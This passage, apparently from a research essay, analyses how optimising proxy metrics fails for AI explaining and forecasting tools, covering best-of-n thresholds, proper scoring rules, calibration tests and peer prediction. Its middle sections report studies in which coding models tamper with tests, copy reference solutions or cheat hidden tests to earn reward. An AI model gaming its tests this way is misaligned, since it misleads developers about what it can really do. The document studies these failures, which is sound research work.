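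Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping optimisation in time. Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Optimisation should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's full steepness. On the three-line page, the angle is 45 degrees and the full steepness is 1.41, so the threshold is 1.0. The rating rises at 1.41 per unit of distance until the page is full and at 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops the tool when the page is full, which is where quality is highest.

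In the experiments the rule prevented the fall every time, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most would still be rising. It also needs a sound bound on θ, and if the bound is too small, the rule may not prevent the fall. For an explaining tool, the developers would need to know how far readers' ratings could diverge from what the readers learn, which is close to the information they lack. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. With the penalty, the gold score stopped rising sooner but was no better at a given divergence.

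### Thresholds in best-of-n

Selection can go too far as well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the "hacking threshold" of a method as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy and the divergence go on rising. For best-of-n, the threshold depends on how quality varies with a draft's rank u on the proxy. Let quality be u − u¹⁰⁰. It rises with rank over the lower 95 per cent of drafts and collapses to zero at the very top, where the reward model is badly wrong. The average of uᵏ for the best of n drafts is n/(n + k), so expected quality is

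n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100).

Quality peaks at 0.82 when n = 10. It falls back to 0.49, the same as a single random draft, at n = 100, and to 0.09 at n = 1,000. Even when a proxy judges 95 per cent of drafts correctly, further optimisation can therefore start to lower quality at only 1.4 nats, less than best-of-16 uses.

Expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point if quality itself turns at most once as rank rises. The paper claims this for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose quality drops among high-ranked drafts but recovers at the very top, following u − u¹⁰⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, where u is a draft's proxy rank from 0 to 1. Average quality then falls from 0.82 at n = 10 to 0.18 at n = 1,000, and rises to 0.51 at n = 10,000. When quality does turn at most once, developers can find the best n by scoring one sample of drafts on both the proxy and the true goal. They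 can also soften the choice by picking high-scoring drafts with high probability instead of always taking the top one. In a simulation where the proxy misranked only the top 5 per cent of responses, a softened choice beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 per cent from about n = 50.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured such declines against correct answers instead of a gold reward model. They sampled up to 512 answers to each question from a 3-billion-parameter language model and used a reward model to pick one.

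| Questions | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The same amount of selection, about 5.2 nats, lowered accuracy from its peak by a tenth on the first set and by nine tenths on the last, so no single n is safe across topics. The reward model ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong answer to one question first out of 1,000, and ranked a short, correct answer to another question 976th.

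Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, which would make it an extremal failure. They tested a remedy in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. When it predicts poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so they lower the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.1 per cent. On BigBench-Hard, they did best by choosing answers on familiarity alone, with 22.1 per cent. These results support the extremal explanation, though the familiar answers also tended to be shorter and to follow the required format, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole cause.

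### Testing the order

The decline that Yu and colleagues reported does not fit the sequence, because nobody had trained the language model against the proxy. If their explanation is right, selection alone produced extremal failure, with no causal stage before it.

Causal failure can also come first. If an A/B test with thousands of readers compares the current page with a copy that is merely more polished, the copy wins only because of its presentation. This is the weakest optimisation on the scale, yet it brings no gain in quality, while best-of-1,000 brings 1.87 units. The failure comes from how the new version was written and has little to do with how many versions the team compares.

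Noise can be the last failure to dominate, since heavy-tailed errors may outweigh the goal only once selection is strong. In the example of strong failure in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the expected goal falls as m^−(b−1) when the cutoff score m rises. Doubling the cutoff leaves a quarter of the expected goal with b = 3, and an eighth with b = 4. A larger b means a thinner tail, so in this example the expected goal falls faster when the noise looks milder. Real reward models have shown little sign of such heavy tails, so this is more a theoretical exception than a common danger.

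The evidence on adversarial failure is the hardest to fit into any order. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for it, but warned that it might appear abruptly in stronger ones. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, saw it even in small models. They trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems and deliberately gave them permission to change the tests, without telling them to use it. Many attempts interfered with the tests from the first step. Most of these failed, and after about ten steps the models turned to solving the problems. After about 25 steps the interference returned, now succeeded, and became the dominant behaviour. The pattern held for both models in five repeated runs.

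The outcome depended on how much reward honest work could earn. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them and never relapsed, but the other solved fewer and still relapsed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions counted in each update, both models relapsed sooner. In the combined model's terms, they had changed the relative cost of quality. The open permission was also essential, and Wu and Tang do not claim that real products are set up this way. Gao and colleagues' models could only write text for a reward model to score, so they had no comparable opportunity, however capable they were.

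*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, ran into the same trade-off. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference solution. When a model can't produce a correct program, its cheats may be the only answers that earn any reward, so training reinforces them heavily. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model to prevent this, but they still found some cheating, such as rewriting the easy operations and leaving the computationally demanding ones unchanged.

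*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for models with higher general ability, measured by a multiple-choice benchmark, but even the strongest models had one. This counts against a rule that more capable systems always game more. It doesn't show that capability makes systems safe, because a stronger model may also find exploits that the hidden tests miss, and METR's results in June 2026 show that a highly capable model can cheat often enough to make its score uninterpretable. Greater capability makes both honest work and gaming easier, so it can shift the balance between them either way.

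When the adversary is an outsider, the developers' own effort matters still less. The third party in the combined model needs a noise of 1.98 to match the average winner of 2 drafts, 4.06 for 16 drafts and 6.61 for 1,000. If its costs grow with the square of the noise, harder selection among honest drafts makes the attack more expensive, and matching the best of 1,000 costs about eleven times as much as matching the best of 2. But whether the outsider attacks depends on what it stands to gain, and a lobby with a large stake would attack a tool that had never been optimised. In practice, optimisation and attacks may still increase together, since heavily tuned tools often have large audiences, which are worth manipulating.

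### Understanding, trust and accuracy

None of these experiments followed one epistemic metric from weak selection to strong training while also tracking the goal and the outsiders, so any comparison between the three families is an inference from separate studies.

For measures of understanding, the order in which the failures dominate probably depends on the instrument. Causal failure is likely to dominate self-ratings from the first redesign, because ease and polish are easy to add and a single change of format can move self-ratings the wrong way, as it did for the physics students who felt they learned more from the lecture. With a short quiz, noise is the larger problem at first, because five questions measure little. Long tuning would then narrow the explanations to the tested points. Studies of school tests have measured such narrowing, but no study has measured it in an AI tool tuned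 on a quiz. Few outsiders care whether a particular reader understands the minimum wage, so adversarial failure should mostly come from people who are paid to take part, such as contractors with a bonus and quiz respondents.

Measures of trust are the most open to causal failure. Developers usually have many ratings, so noise is small, and in a randomised experiment even invented citations raised trust. The evidence that causal failure dominates early is therefore stronger for trust than for understanding. What happens under the strongest optimisation is guesswork. Readers might get used to a tool that flatters them or cites too much, or they might tire of it, in which case trust ratings would fall and developers could see the problem. The developer's own company usually has the strongest interest in raising trust, because it profits from trust whether or not the tool deserves it.

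For accuracy, the order in which the failures dominate depends on how it is measured. When raters judge it, accuracy behaves like trust, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. When answers are scored against a key, presentation doesn't affect the score, and noise dominates first. If a team tests ten equally good versions with a true accuracy of 90 per cent on 200 questions, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 93 per cent by luck. Errors in the key dominate only once the score approaches the share of its entries that are correct. This order follows from arithmetic, but how soon a real system reaches the second stage depends on the key.

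Public verdicts on disputed claims differ from both. Partisans had reasons to sway Community Notes before any AI writer began to optimise for "helpful" ratings, and bettors have a reason to influence the source that settles a market as soon as they place their bets. For a fact-checker whose verdicts reach many people, adversarial failure may well be the first serious failure, even if the developers have optimised no further than choosing between two versions.

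## How far scoring rules can protect measures of accuracy

A confident tone can win a rater's approval, and a lobby can fill the web with pages that support its claim, but neither improves a forecast's score when developers check it against what later happened. For some scoring rules, there is also a proof that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. There can be no such proof for ratings of trust or understanding. However, the proof depends on conditions that ordinary uses of forecasts and AI answers often violate.

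### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Both sides expand to q² − 2pq + p. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so reporting anything other than p gives a worse score on average. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

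Absolute error, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks just as reasonable. The table gives the expected penalties for a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure.

| Reported probability | Brier penalty | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, this forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

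The Brier score also rewards finding things out. Suppose some research is equally likely to move the forecaster from 70 per cent to 50 or to 90. The expected penalty after the research is the average of 0.25 and 0.09, which is 0.17, compared with 0.21 without it. A forecaster can therefore lower the expected penalty only by learning more or reporting more honestly, and developers want both. The proof concerns averages, so luck still affects who scores best over a small number of questions.

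### A prize for first place

The proof assumes that forecasters care about their expected score, but in most contests they care about coming first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 80 and 90 per cent. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20 per cent chance. If she reports 95 per cent instead, she wins if the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. Her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.16 to 0.18.

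In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict American college basketball games. He said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest changes to a report don't affect who wins. They propose a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two entrants, each one's chance of winning is a half, plus half the margin by which their score beats the other's. Entrants maximise that chance by maximising a proper score, which makes honesty the best strategy again.

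The lottery is a poor way to find the better forecaster. Suppose the true probability is always 90 per cent, and one entrant reports 90 and the other 80. The better entrant wins a single lottery 50.5 per cent of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize approaches 100 per cent as questions are added, but in this example it takes about 27,000 questions to reach 95 per cent. Ranking the entrants by total Brier score would take about 100 questions, provided they stayed honest. Separate lotteries guarantee honesty only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

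Paying every forecaster according to their score avoids the trade-off, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to administer. Developers whose AI models compete on a forecasting leaderboard face the same temptation as the basketball contestants if most of the publicity goes to the top model.

### Choosing the questions

An honest forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which depends on how uncertain the question is. Someone who answers only when 95 per cent sure averages about 0.05, and someone who answers when 70 per cent sure averages 0.21, though both are honest and may know the same amount. The AI writer on Community Notes similarly improved its hit rate by skipping posts.

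Developers can reduce this advantage by comparing each forecast with a reference forecast, such as the average of all forecasters' predictions. If the reference is r, a forecaster who believes p expects to beat it by (r − p)², which is never negative. Someone paid the total of these margins therefore never expects to lose money by answering another question.

Rewarding forecasters for their average margin brings the problem back. Suppose a forecaster differs from the reference by 0.3 on ten questions and by 0.1 on ninety. Answering all of them gives an expected total margin of 1.8, an average of 0.018 per question. Answering only the first ten halves the total to 0.9 but raises the average to 0.09.

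### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof also treats p as fixed, whatever the forecaster reports. Suppose the explaining tool forecasts whether a region will raise its minimum wage, legislators read the forecast, and each extra 10 percentage points in it makes an increase 3 points more likely. If the tool reports 70 per cent, the probability is 70 per cent.

Reporting 70 per cent gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.210. Reporting 85 per cent gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.201, even though it raises the true probability only to 74.5 per cent, leaving the forecast 10.5 points too high. The score improves because the forecast has made the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. This bias is a causal failure. It differs from tampering with the source that settles a question because the forecast changes the event itself, so even a perfectly reliable source would not prevent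 it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people react to it, as 70 per cent is here. They prove that every strictly proper score has cases like this one, where the only fixed point is not the report with the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the report with the best expected Brier score was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about.

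When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a different proper score can make the error as small as one likes. But the rewards for accuracy then have to vary enormously. A forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. No proper score can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

Even a rule that permitted only fixed points, meaning forecasts that are accurate once people have reacted to them, might not be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts a run on a bank, where forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate because of how readers react. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent therefore score equally well, although a run is unlikely after the first and likely after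 the second.

Stopping the forecaster from taking its own influence into account works better. The tool could publish a forecast, observe the probability that results, and publish that next. If it started at 50 per cent, its next forecasts would be 64, 68.2 and 69.5 per cent, and they would settle at 70. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such training methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

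### Guessing and abstaining

Most AI answers come without a probability, and most benchmarks mark them only as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under such grading, answering "I don't know" never improves the expected score. It earns zero, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores about 68 and gives about 32 false answers, so a developer who chooses between models by score will choose one that guesses over one that abstains.

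Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. A model with confidence c then expects c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent (printed as 2 in the paper, but 3 by its formula) and 9 for 90 per cent. With a deduction of 1 point, guessing on the 40 unknown questions would cut the model's score from 60 to about 36.

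When the threshold is stated, the best policy is the same whatever the penalty: answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bolder one under others. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They base their argument that grading sustains hallucination on these incentives, and do not report training a model under the new rule.

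A developer could also ask for a stated confidence with each answer, but applying the Brier score to the confidence alone would be a mistake, because a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of zero and receive a perfect score. The developer could fix this by giving a point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. This combined score can be derived from the threshold rule, rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q, so averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. These amounts are half the combined score. Under either version, the absurd answer with zero confidence earns nothing, the same as abstaining.

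### A legal model that stopped answering

Penalties for errors make it safer for a model not to answer, so developers also need to check how often it answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with a reward based on citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the model answered correctly or at all. They tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

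| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, and they argue formally that never committing to an answer is optimal under such a reward. But their experiment does not establish that the model learned to avoid commitment. They instructed the model to put its answer on the last line and cut off every response at 256 tokens. Because the reward favored longer responses, the average length grew to about 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without repeating the test with a higher limit. The improvement in accuracy on questions the model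 answered is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set that accuracy fell. The experiment also used only one model and one training run.

Whatever the cause, the share of questions answered shows the collapse immediately, whereas an error penalty would have been slow to expose it. With 1 point off for each wrong answer, the average score per question falls only from 0.10 to 0.03. With 3 points off, it rises from −0.70 to −0.04, because a model should then answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right, and this one is right barely more than half the time. The penalty correctly discourages bad guesses, but a model that can't answer gets the same zero as one that has merely run out of room.

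### Calibration without knowledge

Developers often test stated confidence for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Calibration is useful, but it is a poor measure of knowledge. A fact-checker that is right on 80 per cent of claims would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "80 per cent sure" to every verdict, but readers would not learn which verdicts to doubt.

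In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain, and the other correctly alternates between 100 and 0 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, and the refinement part measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. These two forecasters differ only in refinement, so Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score.

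Always reporting the base rate requires knowing it, but Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without that knowledge. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who can't randomise will lose, because Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. Randomising lets the forecaster bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, for any sequence of outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, state the usual condition that Nature may see everything the forecaster does except the result of the randomisation.

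Other tests are no harder to fool. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a weak test that compares the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster can pass it by keeping a running total of forecasts minus outcomes and reporting 100 per cent when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive and 50 when it is zero. After the first day the total is always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency. The individual forecasts can still be very inaccurate. For the sequence rain, rain, dry, rain, dry, dry, the average Brier penalty is 0.54, more than twice the penalty for reporting 50 per cent every day.

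One might hope to design a stricter test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, had already shown that for any test that accepts true probabilities, someone can produce forecasts that it will not reject on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni state the conditions for their own theorem as follows:

- Whatever process generates the data, a forecaster who reports its true probabilities fails with probability at most ε.
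- The test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made so far. It ignores what the forecaster would have predicted had events gone differently.
- The forecaster knows the test, or knows the odds with which the tester will choose each possible test.
- The forecaster may randomise.

Under these conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, where δ can be any positive number. If the test wrongly fails a true expert 5 per cent of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass with a probability as close to 95 per cent as they like, however much data the tester collects.

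The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. A forecaster who knew which random process Nature was using could pass with probability at least 1 − ε by reporting that process's true probabilities. A minimax theorem, under which it roughly doesn't matter which side commits first, then implies that a single randomised strategy does almost as well against every process.

The theorem does not apply to a cut-off on the Brier score, but only because such a cut-off breaks the first condition. If a tester failed everyone with an average penalty above 0.2, a forecaster who correctly gave 50 per cent for each of a long series of coin tosses would fail. The Brier score can show who forecasts better on a set of questions, but one forecaster's score does not show how much they know unless we also know how predictable the events were.

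### Ways around the theorem

Comparing forecasters on the same questions largely solves this problem, if at least one of them is informed. If an informed forecaster reports the true probability p and another reports q, the second forecaster's expected Brier penalty is higher by (q − p)². No strategy can make it lower than the informed forecaster's. With a gap of 0.2 between their reports on each of 100 independent questions, the informed forecaster will score better at least about 98 per cent of the time. An ignorant rival could match the informed forecaster by copying, so forecasters must submit their reports before seeing each other's. If nobody is informed, the comparison still produces a winner, and the ranking doesn't show that the winner is ignorant. Olszewski and Sandroni cite work by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and by Feinberg and Stewart on the theory of tests with several experts.

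Limits on computation may help, because the theorem proves that a passing strategy exists but does not show that it is practical to find. Olszewski and Sandroni point to results by Fortnow and Vohra on forecasters with bounded computing power. These limits offer little protection for calibration, however. Gupta and Ramdas cite several published randomised procedures whose calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. A developer should therefore not count on calibration being too hard to fake.

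Testers can undermine the third condition by keeping the test secret. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy guarantees even a small chance of passing each test that meets the first two conditions with ε = 0.5. Testers can also require a complete theory at the start, with predictions for every possible course of events, rather than just a forecast for each day. The second condition then no longer applies, and in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Few human experts could supply such a theory. An AI model comes closer, because developers can ask a frozen copy what it would forecast after events that never happened, though this doesn't by itself provide a workable test.

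### Questions that never resolve

All of these methods need observed outcomes. Nobody will ever observe whether an explanation of the minimum-wage dispute was fair to both sides, so developers have to rely on people's judgements. Peer prediction rewards such judgements without an observed outcome, by paying raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports.

The simplest form of peer prediction pays two raters when they agree. Suppose half of all explanations are fair, and a rater who reads carefully judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. Two careful raters whose errors are independent agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If both call everything fair without reading, they always agree. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which neither rater can gain by changing strategy alone and the reports contain no information about which explanations are fair.

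The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 40 per cent call an explanation fair when respondents had predicted 30, that answer scores roughly ln(40/30), or 0.29. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so an honest answer is more likely to be surprisingly common. This makes honest answering an equilibrium, but Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents. Later versions work with small groups. All peer-prediction methods still have uninformative equilibria, because when all the other raters ignore the question,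 a rater gains nothing by considering it.

Newer methods try to make honest reporting the equilibrium with the highest payoff. One method takes the rate at which two raters agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which they would agree on unrelated items. Two careful raters then earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average, and two who call everything fair earn 1 − 1 = 0. But raters can coordinate on something easy to observe. If half the explanations are long and both raters call only the long ones fair, they agree every time and earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 without reading any of them.

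Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this weakness is shared by all methods that pay raters based only on their reports, work for any group of three or more, and need no prior knowledge of how the raters' information is distributed. For each such method, there is some situation in which honesty is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful reading takes effort and checking a superficial cue doesn't, there is a situation in which every rater is better off using the cue. The theorems do not imply that raters will always find such a cue. In some experiments, participants reported honestly, and in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

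Their alternative is to check some reports against a trusted evaluator and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose the evaluator is right 90 per cent of the time, and the effort of careful reading is equivalent to 0.06 of the reward for agreeing with the evaluator. A careful rater agrees 74 per cent of the time, or 0.24 above chance, while a rater who goes by length does no better than chance. Checking a quarter of the reports is then enough to make up for the effort, since 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06, and a rater's incentive to be honest doesn't depend on what the other raters do.

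Adding peer prediction to the unchecked reports increases the number of checks needed. In the same example, the developers would have to check about 68 per cent of the reports before all raters preferred the honest equilibrium to judging by length, because peer prediction still rewards raters for using that shared cue on the unchecked reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under mild conditions, no known method of the kind they consider needs fewer checks than the fixed payment.

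The result assumes that the trusted evaluator may be noisy but is not biased. That is a reasonable approximation for peer grading of students' essays, where a teaching assistant can mark a sample. But nobody can verify whether an explanation of the minimum wage is fair, so raters who expect a check will do best by learning to predict the evaluator's opinion, including any bias in it.

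## Which failures better metric design can remove, and which it cannot

A metric's design determines what it counts, who answers, when, and on which questions, but how hard developers optimise it, who else acts on it and what depends on the result are part of its use. A seven-point rating of understanding does little harm as a monthly check on the minimum-wage tool, but it can spoil the tool once developers train a model on it. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* similarly separates finding a metric closer to the goal from keeping people from exploiting the remaining gap. Better design narrows that gap, but the pressure to exploit it depends mostly on how the metric is used.

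### The loss that noise always causes

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional failure "cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric diverges from the goal among the top scores. This applies both to the overestimate in the winner's score, which a fresh test or shrinkage can correct afterwards, and to the shortfall, which never quite reaches zero while the metric is inexact. It does not imply that the shortfall must stay large or, heavy tails aside, that selection leaves anyone worse off.

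If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the shortfall from picking the highest-scoring of n drafts is (1 − ρ) times the gain from a perfect measure, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. For the five-question quiz, with ρ = 0.6, the shortfall is 0.71 standard deviations at n = 16. With 38 similar questions, ρ rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 0.18. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 440 questions, more than any reader would answer. Developers could split them among about 90 readers of the same draft, though differences between readers would add some noise.

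Regressional failure disappears completely only if the metric is the goal. Suppose a newspaper wants a fact-checking tool for 500 claims it has already collected, and experts have correctly settled every one. The share of the 500 that the tool gets right is exactly what the newspaper wants to know. If the newspaper also plans to use the tool on next year's claims, the 500 are only a sample, and the score is again a noisy measure of the goal.

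### A page without caveats

Much extremal failure comes from what a metric leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gave the standard model of omission, which the philosopher Sven Neth sets out and criticises in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In the model, the state of the world has several features, each with a lowest possible value, and improving any of them uses limited resources. The goal depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some. If optimisation settles on a state with the highest possible proxy value, every omitted feature ends at its lowest value, because otherwise the proxy could be raised by moving resources from an omitted feature to a counted one.

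Suppose a page has room for 200 words, divided between x words of evidence and y words of caveats. Suppose also that readers' understanding is G = √x + √y, so each extra word of either kind adds less than the one before. The metric counts only evidence.

| Page | Evidence | Caveats | Metric | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 100 | 17.1 |
| Full, with the caveats kept | 150 | 50 | 150 | 19.3 |
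| Highest metric | 200 | 0 | 200 | 14.1 |
| Highest understanding | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 |

The metric is a good guide until the page is full. After that, each added word of evidence displaces a caveat, and readers eventually understand less than they did from the original page. The metric also gives the best page the same score as the original.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw a stronger conclusion, that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Neth objects that their theorem yields a large loss only if the omitted feature can fall low enough, and that its main condition excludes any goal with a worst possible value. Both objections apply to epistemic metrics. A page cannot contain fewer than zero words of caveats, and a test of understanding has a lowest score, so their conclusion does not apply to the explaining tool.

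Neth proposes two conditions that do carry over. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot reach that state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every state in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually does worse than making no change.

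Both conditions hold in the table. If caveats mattered only a fifth as much, so that G = √x + 0.2√y, the original page would be worth 11.4, the page without caveats 14.1 and the best page 14.4. Minimal Balance would still hold, but Actual Balance would not, and a team that ignored caveats would gain 2.7 over its old page and end up only 0.3 below the best one. Developers can investigate which case applies by giving some readers a page without caveats and testing them a week later. For a question on which economists disagree, Actual Balance is the safer assumption, because a page without caveats presents an open dispute as settled.

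### Metrics that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines exactly what it takes for a metric to be safe to optimise without limit. It calls a proxy and a goal hackable if one way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal. If no such pair of behaviours exists, the proxy and goal are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

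A proxy can sometimes leave things out and still meet this standard. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward that counts only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two. Their rule of thumb is that an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy counts.

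The rule must be stricter when the counted items differ in value. Suppose an explanation can include findings on employment, worth 3 to the reader, findings on prices, worth 2, and caveats, worth 1.5, which the metric leaves out. Although the caveats are worth less than either set of findings, the metric scores employment alone higher than prices with caveats (3 against 2), while the second is worth more to the reader (3.5 against 3). The omission is harmless only if the caveats are worth no more than 1, the smallest gap between any two different scores the metric can give. Few metrics of explanation quality are likely to meet that condition for caveats.

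The standard is almost impossible to meet for systems that can randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any sufficiently rich set of randomised behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two is constant. A language model that writes a new explanation for each reader is randomised in this way. Suppose it can write three kinds of explanation, worth 10, 6 and 0 to readers, and the metric scores them 10, 3 and 0. The metric ranks the three correctly. But a tool that writes the best kind 45 per cent of the time and the worst kind otherwise averages 4.5 on both scales. The metric therefore scores it above a tool that always writes the middle kind (4.5 against 3), even though the middle kind is better for readers (6 against 4.5).

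Considering only tools that already score close to the maximum does not restore the guarantee, but it can make the errors small. In the same example, a tool that writes the best kind 95 per cent of the time and the worst kind otherwise scores 9.5 on the metric, while one that mixes 90 per cent of the best kind with 10 per cent of the middle kind scores 9.3. Choosing the first tool leaves readers only 0.1 worse off. The metric and the goal agree at the maximum, since both are highest when a tool always writes the best kind.

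Useful unhackable proxies that differ from the goal exist when the choice is among a fixed, finite set of behaviours. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition, which fails when there are only two behaviours. In an A/B test between two pages of different quality, for example, a metric can rank the pages correctly, reverse their order or score them equally, so any metric that distinguishes them without misranking them must rank them as the goal does.

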